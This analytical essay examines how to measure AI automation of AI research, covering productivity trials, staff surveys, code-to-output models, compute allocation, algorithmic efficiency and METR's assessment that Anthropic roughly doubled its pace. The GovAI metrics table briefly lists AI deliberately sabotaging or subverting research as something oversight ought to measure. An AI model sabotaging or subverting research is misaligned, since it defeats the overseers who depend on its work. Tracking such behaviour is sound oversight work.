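Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of its staff's most open-ended tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic uses "open-ended" differently, to mean problems with no clear specification. In its example, Claude took about two hours to find out why a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, which would normally take two or three days of work. That is very useful to an AI company, but it is closer to the engineering that the agents in Kirgis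 and colleagues' study managed than to the research questions they failed to answer.

The failures are compatible with the claim that Claude leads 26% of the work at Anthropic, because a person still supervises and corrects everything Claude leads. But they suggest that the remaining work includes some of the hardest parts to automate.

### Which measures would move first

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research, its effect on the pace of progress, and people's ability to oversee it. The paper comes from GovAI, an AI governance research centre.

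| Type | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experimental | AI's scores on research tasks; the performance of AI alone compared with people and mixed teams; how often oversight catches deliberate sabotage by AI; tests for misaligned behaviour; the fall in compute needed for a given score |
| Survey-based | Staff estimates of how much AI helps them; AI's role in high-stakes decisions |
| Operational | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's work; attempts by AI to subvert research |
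| Organisational | The number of researchers and the spread of their performance; how the company divides its compute; compute's share of research spending; what AI may do without human approval |

Capability tests are leading indicators, because AI has to be able to do research before it can take over the work. But test scores may rise long before AI's share of research does, since a model that does well on a test may still fit badly into a company's daily work. A company's list of what AI may do without approval should also change early, because the company has to let agents start large experiments by themselves, for example, before they can do so routinely.

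How researchers spend their time is a better indicator of whether automation is happening. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking this with software that uses AI to classify what is on a researcher's screen. If researchers spent less time writing code and designing experiments and more time instructing AI and reviewing its work, that would be strong evidence of automation, and it could appear before models started improving faster. But the software can't record how hard someone is thinking, and a change in the company's priorities could produce the same pattern.

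The share of code written by AI was once a leading indicator too, but it is now over 90% and can't rise much further. The share of tasks that AI leads can still rise a lot. AI's role in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to launch a training run, would be even more informative. For each major decision, staff could record whether AI proposed the options and whether they adopted its recommendation without significant changes. Chan and colleagues expect companies to regard these records as highly sensitive because they would reveal strategy. They suggest that governments collect the records confidentially and perhaps combine them across the industry.

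The compute needed to reach a given score is a lagging measure, because it falls only after someone has found a better method. Headcount may lag even more. Chan and colleagues point out that people can become more valuable as AI takes over the work around them, so a company that is automating research could keep hiring researchers almost until it no longer needed them.

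## From more code to faster research

Faster coding speeds up AI progress only if engineers turn the time they save into more code, the code raises researchers' total output, and that output improves models even though compute is scarce. Some of the gain disappears at each step. An observer could therefore announce a takeoff too early by counting only lines of code, or miss one by dismissing the extra code as worthless.

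### Timing developers with and without AI

The most direct way to find out whether AI saves time is to randomize when people may use it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran such a trial for METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers, who chose 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI use for each task.

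Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI. Before they started, they had expected it to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed that it had cut it by 20%. Among outside experts, machine-learning specialists had predicted that AI would cut the time by 38%, and economists by 39%.

We can learn little from the trial about how much AI helps programmers today, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, fewer than half had used the study's AI code editor before, and their projects had unusually high standards. But it does show that experienced people can badly misjudge AI's effect on their own work, and staff surveys depend on that judgement.

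METR (2026) started a second study in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

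Some developers declined to take part in METR's study. Between 30% and 50% of those METR asked were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from joining.

This kind of selection can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer's tasks would all take equally long without AI, and AI cuts the time by 5% for three quarters of them and by 80% for the rest. The overall saving is about 24%, but if the developer keeps the tasks AI helps with most out of the study, the measured saving is only 5%. Developers have more reason to hold tasks back as AI improves, so the overall saving could grow a lot while the measured saving barely changes.

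It is also getting harder to tell how many hours a developer spends on each task, since they may start an agent on one task and work on another while it runs. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, or giving developers fixed tasks instead of letting them choose. It could also allow or forbid AI for each developer rather than for each task, but then even more people might refuse to join.

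Another way to estimate time savings is to use records of what agents did. METR (2026) used them to study seven of its own technical staff in January 2026, and estimated that AI made the tasks they did with Claude Code 1.5 to 13 times as fast. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the gain in productivity. Someone who does certain tasks ten times as fast probably doesn't produce ten times as much of value.

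### What people report

Staff surveys give much larger gains than the trials. The fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's staff comes from the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive the model made them, compared with having no AI. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about four.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* sets out several things staff might have meant by "four times as productive". They might have meant that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, or that AI was worth as much as working four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. The second would be a far bigger gain, because people with AI take on many tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

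Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood thought a true fourfold speed-up at everything was very unlikely, and guessed that the speed-up was about 1.55 times. By August his estimate was 1.7, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

Survey answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median answers to three questions about the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard. The dashboard would have taken much longer to build by hand, but it may not matter much to the project.

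Even the lower figures may be too high. METR looked at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest answers of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may not be typical.

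The 2025 trial gives a rough idea of how far to discount such answers. Developers thought their tasks took 0.8 times as long with AI, but they took 1.19 times as long, so the developers overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overstated theirs by the same factor, their fourfold gain would be about 2.7-fold. But there is no particular reason to expect the same error, since Anthropic's staff know the tools much better.

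Surveys might still help detect a change. Lifland and colleagues note that the gain reported by Anthropic's staff rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. If people always exaggerate by the same proportion, the rise is real even though both figures are wrong. But the surveys have not been very consistent. Anthropic polled 130 people about Mythos but fewer than 20 about each of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers about the value of employees' work, and wants to ask the same people the same questions over time.

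People can also misjudge single achievements. In the first weeks of using Mythos, some Anthropic staff believed it had independently made major research contributions. When the company followed up, it found the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, or different in kind. Some apparent discoveries were a person's ideas that Mythos had reliably carried out.

### From eight times the code to a researcher's output

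Thomas Kwa tried in July 2026 to avoid asking people how productive they felt. He started from Anthropic's report that its engineers were merging eight times as much code, and worked out what this implied for researcher uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's useful output. The simplest version of his calculation describes research output as

Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Here C is the amount of code and N is the amount of other research work, such as thinking, running experiments and writing. Kwa sets β, the share of time that coding took before AI, at one half. If C rises eightfold and N stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

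The value of β is a guess, roughly the median of the values that seemed reasonable to the people Kwa asked. If coding took only a third of researchers' time, the uplift would be exactly 2, and if it took 70%, it would be 4.3.

The formula above assumes that σ, the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, is 1. Kwa repeated the calculation for other values of σ and found that the uplift hardly changed.

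| σ | How much faster people code per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

When σ is low, extra code is worth little without more of the other work in research, so researchers move time from coding to that work. To produce eight times as much code in the coding time that remains, they must be coding about 23 times as fast, which frees a lot of time for the rest of their research. When σ is high, code can replace other work, so researchers spend nearly all their time coding and need a much smaller speed-up to produce eight times as much code. Overall, research speeds up by about the same amount in both cases, because the larger coding speed-up when σ is low makes up for the lower value of the extra code.

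The close agreement is partly luck. For values of σ near 1, the effect of σ on the result is proportional to (ln M)²/2 − ln M, where M is the factor by which code increased. This expression is zero when M is e², or about 7.4, which happens to be close to eight. The method would work much less well on Anthropic's later figure of 45 times the code, for which the same equations give an uplift of 3.7 if σ is 0.5 and about 12 if σ is 2.

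The larger problem is that each line of code may accomplish less than it used to. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has become 1.83 times as wordy, Kwa's central estimate from the trial, the eightfold increase is really 4.4-fold. AI may also speed up unimportant code more than important code, which alone would lower the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. With both adjustments, the uplift falls to between 1.84 and 2.08.

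Kwa doubts that AI's wordier code explains much more than a factor of two in the increase. Anthropic's code per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, then 5.8 times, then 8 times. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that rise, so a switch from human code to wordier AI code can't account for most of the rise.

Some of the new code works but barely matters. Kwa says people at METR now build things like a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another, or redo all of a project's statistics for a single check. The model partly accounts for this, because additional code adds less and less when σ is low. But it also assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that best advances research, whereas some may be writing more code because AI has made it fun.

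Nate Rush, who co-led the 2025 trial, takes these objections more seriously than Kwa does. In a comment on a draft, Rush suggested the code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave about 2.5 times as much real code, which gives an uplift of only 1.6 by Kwa's formula. Rush also thought Kwa had changed his mind too much because of a single metric.

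Kwa's own best estimate, which counts only coding agents, is about 2.5. The true figure could be higher if AI also helps with the rest of the job. For example, making all other work 1.3 times as fast would raise the basic result from 2.83 to 3.2.

I think Rush's objection is the strongest point in this exchange, because only someone inside Anthropic can check how much of the code is useful.

### What happens to the extra code elsewhere

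Public software projects give some idea of how much can be lost after the code is written. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who started using AI tools with similarly active developers from one year earlier, because people who seemed not to be using AI in the same year might have been using it privately.

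The gains shrank at every stage between writing code and releasing software. The table shows the estimated effect of using all three kinds of tool in the study: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
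| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits, a measure of coding activity, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute this gap to the human effort needed at each stage to review, combine and launch the work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next. At that value, if a stage depends equally on code and human effort, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the stage's output by only 26% unless people put in more effort.

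Kwa, by contrast, thinks σ is at least 0.5 for research at Anthropic, because lower values would imply that researchers had almost stopped coding. In his model, researchers can also move the time they save to whatever has become scarce, whereas the 26% limit assumes they can't.

If extra code added as little to output at Anthropic as it did on GitHub, eight times as many lines would produce only about 1.2 times the output. That estimate is probably too low, because a count of releases misses improvements within each release, and a tool built for a company's own researchers doesn't have to find customers. The GitHub data also cover only public projects, and the developers in the study had adopted their tools by the end of 2025.

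Some of the gain from writing more code may also be lost to poor quality. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench's automatic tests. Demirer and colleagues found that developers in four large app marketplaces were launching more new apps, but that people were not using new apps any more than before. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have discovered them yet.

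Work at an AI company may look different. Epoch AI examined contributions to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and estimated the engineering effort in each contributor's working day. The share of days with at least 24 hours' worth of effort rose from 0.7% in the third quarter of 2025 to 8.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI says this suggests a gain from AI but doesn't prove one, because it doesn't know how long the work would have taken without AI.

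### From researchers to the pace of progress

A researcher who gets more done still needs chips to test ideas on. Greenblatt combines the two in a simple rule:

speed of AI research = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour means how fast the company's people effectively work, and compute means the chips available for experiments, both relative to some starting point. The exponents add up to one, so doubling both labour and compute doubles the speed of research. If compute stays the same, Kwa's uplift of 2.83 multiplies the speed of research by 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77. Doubling the speed would require an uplift of about 3.5.

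Faster research also speeds up only part of AI progress. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't directly affect. A 1.77-fold speed-up in research would make overall progress about 1.5 times as fast. Doubling the pace of overall progress would require algorithmic progress to be 2.5 times as fast, which takes an uplift of about 5.3.

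Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents, and considers 0.3 or 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible too. The choice matters a great deal.

| Exponent for labour | Research speed at 2.83 uplift | Overall progress at 2.83 uplift | Uplift that doubles research speed | Uplift that doubles overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.37 times | 1.24 times | 10 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.77 times | 1.51 times | 3.5 | 5.3 |
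| 0.7 | 2.07 times | 1.71 times | 2.7 | 3.7 |

Anthropic is more cautious still. In the Mythos system card, it estimated that doubling the pace of its overall progress would require an uplift of about 40, roughly ten times what it observed. Greenblatt thinks an uplift of 40 would do much more than double the pace, and says the requirement would be around 8 under the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. Anthropic has not published the calculation behind its figure, even though a doubling of the pace due to AI is also its threshold for a warning.

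A threshold that counts only AI's contribution can leave out a lot of acceleration. Kwa says compute is tripling every year, which under Greenblatt's rule speeds up research about 1.6-fold each year even without AI's help. If compute grew eightfold in two years while uplift reached 3.5, research would go about five times as fast, but AI's contribution would have only just reached a factor of two.

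METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, and Lorica reports that METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. AI alone would then have made progress 1.8 times as fast. By Greenblatt's rule, that speedup requires an uplift of about 4.2, which is close to what Anthropic's staff reported in the spring and well above Kwa's and Greenblatt's estimates from the summer.

AI's help may have grown since then, or labour may matter more than the rule assumes. But METR's estimate falls from 2 to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. If AI still accounts for 80% of that smaller acceleration, the required uplift is only about 2, between Greenblatt's August estimate and Kwa's.

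## Compute use and algorithmic efficiency

Research agents run on chips, so handing research to AI should change how a company uses its compute. AI companies use compute for training, experiments and inference. Training runs produce the models a company plans to release. Experiments test ideas for those models, mostly on a smaller scale. Inference means running finished models for customers or for the company's own staff and agents.

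Automation should raise the amount of compute used for internal inference, because agents use compute whenever they work. It could raise or lower the amount used for experiments, because agents come up with more ideas to test but also occupy chips that could have run the tests. Training compute could also rise or fall. A company might train more often because better methods arrive sooner, or it might postpone a large training run to free chips for its agents.

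Chan and colleagues propose comparing the inference an AI company runs internally with the inference it runs for customers. If both triple in a year, the company may simply have grown. If internal inference grows tenfold while customer inference triples, AI is probably doing more of the research, although weak sales could also widen the gap.

They also propose tracking compute's share of research spending, meaning the cost of research compute divided by all research spending, including pay. The share should rise as AI takes over work from people, but it also rises when a company pays for larger training runs, pays more for chips or wastes compute. Recent growth rates would push it up even without automation. Suppose a company spends $2 on research compute for every $1 on research staff, so compute's share is 67%. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows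 fourfold a year. If research compute grew that fast and staff costs grew 2.4-fold, in line with recent headcount growth, the share would reach 77% a year later. A takeoff would stand out only if it raised the share faster than that.

### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can follow chip sales, data-centre construction, power supply and company accounts, but they can't reliably tell from these how much compute a company is using now. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put this year's AI investment by the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion, but some of that pays for future capacity. Chip sales don't show who uses the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Any of them could therefore get more compute quickly by renting chips that already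 exist.

Researchers can estimate a developer's total computing capacity. Epoch AI converted OpenAI's disclosed power capacity into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Google DeepMind's total is harder to estimate because Google divides its chips internally. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts it at about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. World computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, so the gap between the low and high estimates equals about a year of growth at that rate.

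Companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute. The best public estimates come from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, revealed their research compute spending when they went public. Denain and Wu estimated what the companies' released models had cost to train and compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

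| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The error margins are wide because Denain and Wu had to assume how efficiently the companies used their chips and what an hour of chip time cost. One MiniMax model, Hailuo 02, may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%, with a 90% interval from 6% to 24%.

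Most research compute evidently goes to something other than final training runs, but these estimates are of little use for detecting a takeoff. They combine experiments with other research work, such as generating training data, and don't count compute used by research agents separately. They also end before the sharp rise in agent use at OpenAI in 2026.

For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied on press reports of projections from December 2025. These imply expenses of about $9.7 billion for the year, with $4.1 billion for research compute, $2.7 billion for serving customers, and the remaining $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. If all of that remainder paid for research, compute would have made up about 59% of research spending, so the true share was probably higher. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third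 quarter of 2026, but that total doesn't separate research from sales.

Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what share of research spending goes to running AI systems that do research, but they cite OpenAI as reporting in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. A rise from 0.01% to 1% would hardly have affected OpenAI's other research, but a rise from 0.5% to 50% would have diverted about half of its research compute.

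A chart from OpenAI suggests that the figure may be near the low end. As the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes it, the median researcher's daily spending on agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 in late August. If OpenAI had 2,000 researchers who each spent that much every day, the total would be about $440 million a year. OpenAI spent over ten times as much on research compute in 2024. If its research compute spending has tripled each year since, agents would account for about 1% of it. The share could be several times higher, because a few heavy users can spend far more than the median researcher.

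Willison guesses that the steep rise in late July came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, anyone able to watch this spending in real time would have had early warning of a new model.

### Why total compute may hardly change

OpenAI's agents already worked about three quarters of all research hours in August. If they used a few percent of its research compute to do this, a company can automate much of its research without noticeably increasing its total compute.

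Growth makes the change even easier to miss. A company whose compute quadruples in a year adds about 12% a month. It could give a tenth of its chips to agents and, within a month, have as many as before for everything else. No training run would have to shrink, and outsiders would see only the growth they expected.

A software intelligence explosion, by definition, needs no additional chips, because the gains come from using existing chips better. AI is already producing some of these gains. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously made several improvements as part of its work to get more output from the same hardware, which included caching results and rewriting the low-level code that runs on chips. Such changes can let a company run more agents on the same chips, so a count of its chips would not reveal the increase. Epoch AI estimates that worldwide capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold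 in a year, while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Software improvements could produce a gap like this, but so could chips better suited to running agents.

More efficient AI can eventually lead companies to buy more chips, because people use AI more when it costs less. Axios reports that compute costs are falling quickly but usage is growing even faster, so total spending keeps rising. Faster chip purchases could therefore result from a takeoff or just as well from a surge in ordinary demand.

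The number of experiments may not be a better sign of takeoff than the number of chips. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level in August 2026 since tracking began in January 2025. The increase accompanied greater use of Codex, but OpenAI's compute had also grown significantly. If compute per researcher and experiments per researcher both doubled, agents may have added nothing. A simple count also gives a quick test on a tiny model the same weight as an experiment near the size of the largest models. Whitfill and Wu's data could not settle whether research needs more of those large experiments.

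### Subtracting the growth of compute

Algorithmic efficiency is a more direct sign of a software-driven takeoff, because it measures how much capability a company gets from the same compute. To estimate it, an analyst works out how much progress the growth of compute would have produced and treats the rest as the result of better methods. Ho and colleagues do this with the equation

C = k log F + b

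C is a model's capability, measured in the study's original units, each worth about 22 points on the public Epoch Capabilities Index. F is the compute used to train the model, and k is the capability it gains when F rises about 2.7-fold. b is the capability that compute doesn't account for, and it rises as algorithms and data improve.

Ho and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Models within a generation share methods and data but differ in size, so differences in their capability should come mostly from compute. The average k was 0.168.

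The best models gained about 0.55 units a year. If their training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, that growth added 0.168 × ln 4.5, or 0.25 units, and better methods added the other 0.30. Gaining 0.30 units from compute alone would have taken about six times as much compute, since 0.168 × ln 6 is 0.30, so algorithmic efficiency rose about sixfold a year.

The range around that figure is 1 to 50, mainly because k is so uncertain. The first two generations of Llama imply yearly gains of about fivefold and fourfold, but Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold. Ho and colleagues don't know why and are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result.

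A takeoff that doubled the pace would raise the yearly gain from sixfold to 36-fold, which is still inside the range. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, an analyst can detect a change of pace without knowing k, because the amount subtracted for compute is the same every year and any acceleration in capability has to come from the remainder. If the growth of compute changes too, the analyst needs k to separate the effect of compute from the rest. The table shows what would happen with k at 0.168.

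| Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Capability gained per year |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | 6-fold | 0.55 |
| 4.5-fold | 36-fold | 0.85 |
| 27-fold | 6-fold | 0.85 |
| None | 36-fold | 0.60 |

Compute growth can therefore look like a takeoff. A company might increase its training compute 27-fold in one year by committing far more of its chips to a single model, though no company could do this every year for long. Slower compute growth can also hide a takeoff. If a company's algorithmic progress became twice as fast just as it stopped enlarging its training runs, perhaps because it needed the chips for agents, its models would improve only 9% faster than before.

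METR had Anthropic's own compute records for its subtraction, but outsiders mostly have to guess how much compute a company uses. Chan and colleagues note that in 2024 many leading companies stopped disclosing how much compute they used for pretraining, although EU law still requires some disclosure. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of 4 to 6, but an average over several years can't show whether one company's growth sped up over a few months.

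The equation also leaves out the compute a model uses when it answers. If a new model scores higher because it reasons for longer, the whole gain looks like better methods after the subtraction.

Some methods help only when training runs are large. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add no capability until the company gets more compute. Real progress also seems to have depended heavily on scale. Tadepalli cites a study by Gundlach and colleagues that retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. It accounted for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, of which only about 2.6-fold was independent of scale.

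If that is right, a software loop running on a fixed stock of chips might progress far more slowly than the historical rate suggests. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have favoured methods that suit large training runs because compute was growing. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers might have found other kinds of improvement.

### Why prices fall faster than algorithms improve

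Prices are much easier to observe than training compute. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. Ho and colleagues found a smaller, sixfold gain, but they measured the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, while Epoch AI measured the cost of using one.

| What falls | Yearly improvement | Range |
|---|---|---|
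| Training compute for a given overall capability | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Pretraining compute for a given accuracy in predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Inference compute for a given score on a graduate-level science test | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| Cost of a given benchmark score | 13-fold | 9 to 900 in an earlier estimate, depending on the score |

Prices fall for several reasons besides better algorithms. Chip performance per dollar improves by about 1.3-fold a year, according to Tadepalli. Dividing a 13-fold price fall by that figure still leaves a tenfold fall. Sellers can also accept lower profits.

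A company can also make a model cheaper to run by spending more on training, for example by distilling a large model into a small one or training a small model for longer than usual. Tadepalli cites an estimate that a tenfold saving in inference takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. The price of reaching a given score could therefore drop tenfold even if nobody had found a better algorithm.

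If progress is measured by price, a company that improved its algorithms but kept its prices the same would show no progress. Falling prices also don't mean that the best models are improving. Chan and colleagues observe that reaching 50% on a test could get cheaper every year while the best score stayed at 75%.

The inference compute needed for a given score is more informative because it determines how many AI researchers a company can run on its chips, which is why Tadepalli gives it the most weight. But the 3.2-fold estimate comes from the prices of a few models whose weights anyone can download, over about a year and a half. The models that leading companies use internally may be improving at a different rate.

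### The value of better data

Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would resolve 45% of Tadepalli's uncertainty about an explosion, while learning all the other inputs together would resolve 24%. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

Companies could measure how fast algorithmic efficiency is improving much better than outsiders can. They could train models with both last year's and this year's methods, then compare how much compute each needs to reach the same score. Repeating the comparison at several sizes would show how much of the gain depends on scale. The extra training runs would be expensive, but Chan and colleagues suggest reducing the cost by testing only the improvements made after pretraining.

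Companies already track their compute closely for planning and cost control, so reporting how they divide it should be easier. But the figures would show rivals the size and productivity of their research programmes. Chan and colleagues propose confidential industry totals, which could hide the change they are meant to reveal. For example, if one of five equally large companies doubled the share of its compute that it gave to research agents, the industry's share would rise by only a fifth.

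## The inside assessment of Anthropic in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to internal records and staff to judge whether the company's progress had sped up and how much of any speed-up came from AI. This let METR look up many of the figures that outsiders have to guess. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

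METR described its access as unprecedented. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it lists measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, records of training compute, benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI sped up its work, and forecasts of how a future model would perform. METR also had staffing data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Brinsa writes that this was more than METR had expected, although Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR did not try out the unreleased models and had not asked to, so it could not check Anthropic's scores by rerunning the tests.

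One of the most useful records was the date when most employees could first use each model. With these dates, METR could put released and unreleased models on one timeline, so a change in the delay before release would not be mistaken for a change in the pace of progress.

### How much faster

METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion covers well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and a result that someone can grade. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. That range is a judgement, not a confidence interval calculated from data. Most of the team, but not all, agreed with the conclusion.

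The main evidence that readers can examine comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The later rate is about 29 points a year, according to dprkay (2026) in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, so the earlier rate must have been about 15. In the year to October 2026, Anthropic therefore made almost as much progress on the index as it would have made in two years at the earlier rate.

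METR's baseline period already includes a speedup. When reasoning models arrived, progress on Epoch AI's public index rose from about 8 points a year to 15. If the two indexes use comparable units, Anthropic has since doubled that faster pace.

The 95% confidence interval around 1.9 runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of which models to include and the way the index turns test results into points, which makes a bigger difference. Anyone who builds such an index has to assume how much harder some tasks are than others. A new model that starts to solve the hardest tasks in the collection has improved a little if those tasks are only slightly harder than the rest, and a lot if they are far harder.

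METR tried several such assumptions and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the index alone can't rule out that Anthropic's pace had hardly changed. METR settled on "about twice" partly because of other evidence, most of which it could not publish.

Even a real doubling on well-specified tasks might not extend to the rest of research. Naam found a gap between benchmark results and work inside AI companies, which is one reason to expect a smaller gain on messier tasks. An AI company also needs people or models that can decide which experiment to run after a successful one, and the index hardly measures this ability.

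### Why other companies' models lower the estimate

When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The better estimate depends on which explanation is right. If Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, part of the later rise only corrected that error, and 1.4 is closer to the truth. If other companies tune their models to benchmarks, their scores measure real progress poorly, and 1.9 is the better estimate for Anthropic.

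A fairly small error could explain the gap. Suppose Anthropic's models from around October 2025 scored 4 points too low, which is about three months of progress at the old pace. Correcting the error would raise the end of the earlier trend and the beginning of the later one. The earlier pace would become roughly 18 points a year and the later pace 25, an acceleration by a factor of 1.4 instead of 1.9.

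Brinsa notes that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a time before late 2025, which, like a scoring error, could make the later increase look larger than it was. The company might then have sped up by catching up with its rivals, a possibility Todd raised in the spring. But catching up can't easily explain the latest gains, because Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released four days after METR's report, set a record on Epoch AI's index.

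Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, suggests that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores on its own index compared with Epoch AI's. This is nearly the opposite of METR's second explanation, but both could be correct, since a company might tune its models less to public tests and more to its own.

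Another possible explanation is that Anthropic accelerated more than its competitors. Neither figure would then be a mistake, since 1.9 would describe Anthropic and 1.4 something closer to the industry. The 1.9 figure would matter more for judging whether a takeoff had begun anywhere.

### A jump or a faster trend

METR's comparison of two trends assumes that the pace changed and then stayed at its new level. A single jump could produce a similar average over a year. Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looks only at public models can argue that Mythos Preview was a one-off jump and that the pace of progress has otherwise stayed the same.

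Forecasting AI Futures gave a reason to expect this. Leaks suggested that Mythos belonged to a new tier of Anthropic models, larger than Opus. If the extra compute caused the jump, progress would later slow towards its usual pace.

METR's answer draws on the unreleased models. According to Brinsa, their scores kept climbing quickly after Mythos, which made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump. Mowshowitz writes that these models raised the estimate to about 1.9, from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had given in a system card for one of its smaller Haiku models. Access to the internal models therefore changed the headline number only slightly, and was mainly useful for showing that fast progress continued after the jump.

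A jump may still be part of the explanation. After redrawing METR's chart in several ways, dprkay agreed that a jump alone could not explain the data, but found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one fit quite well.

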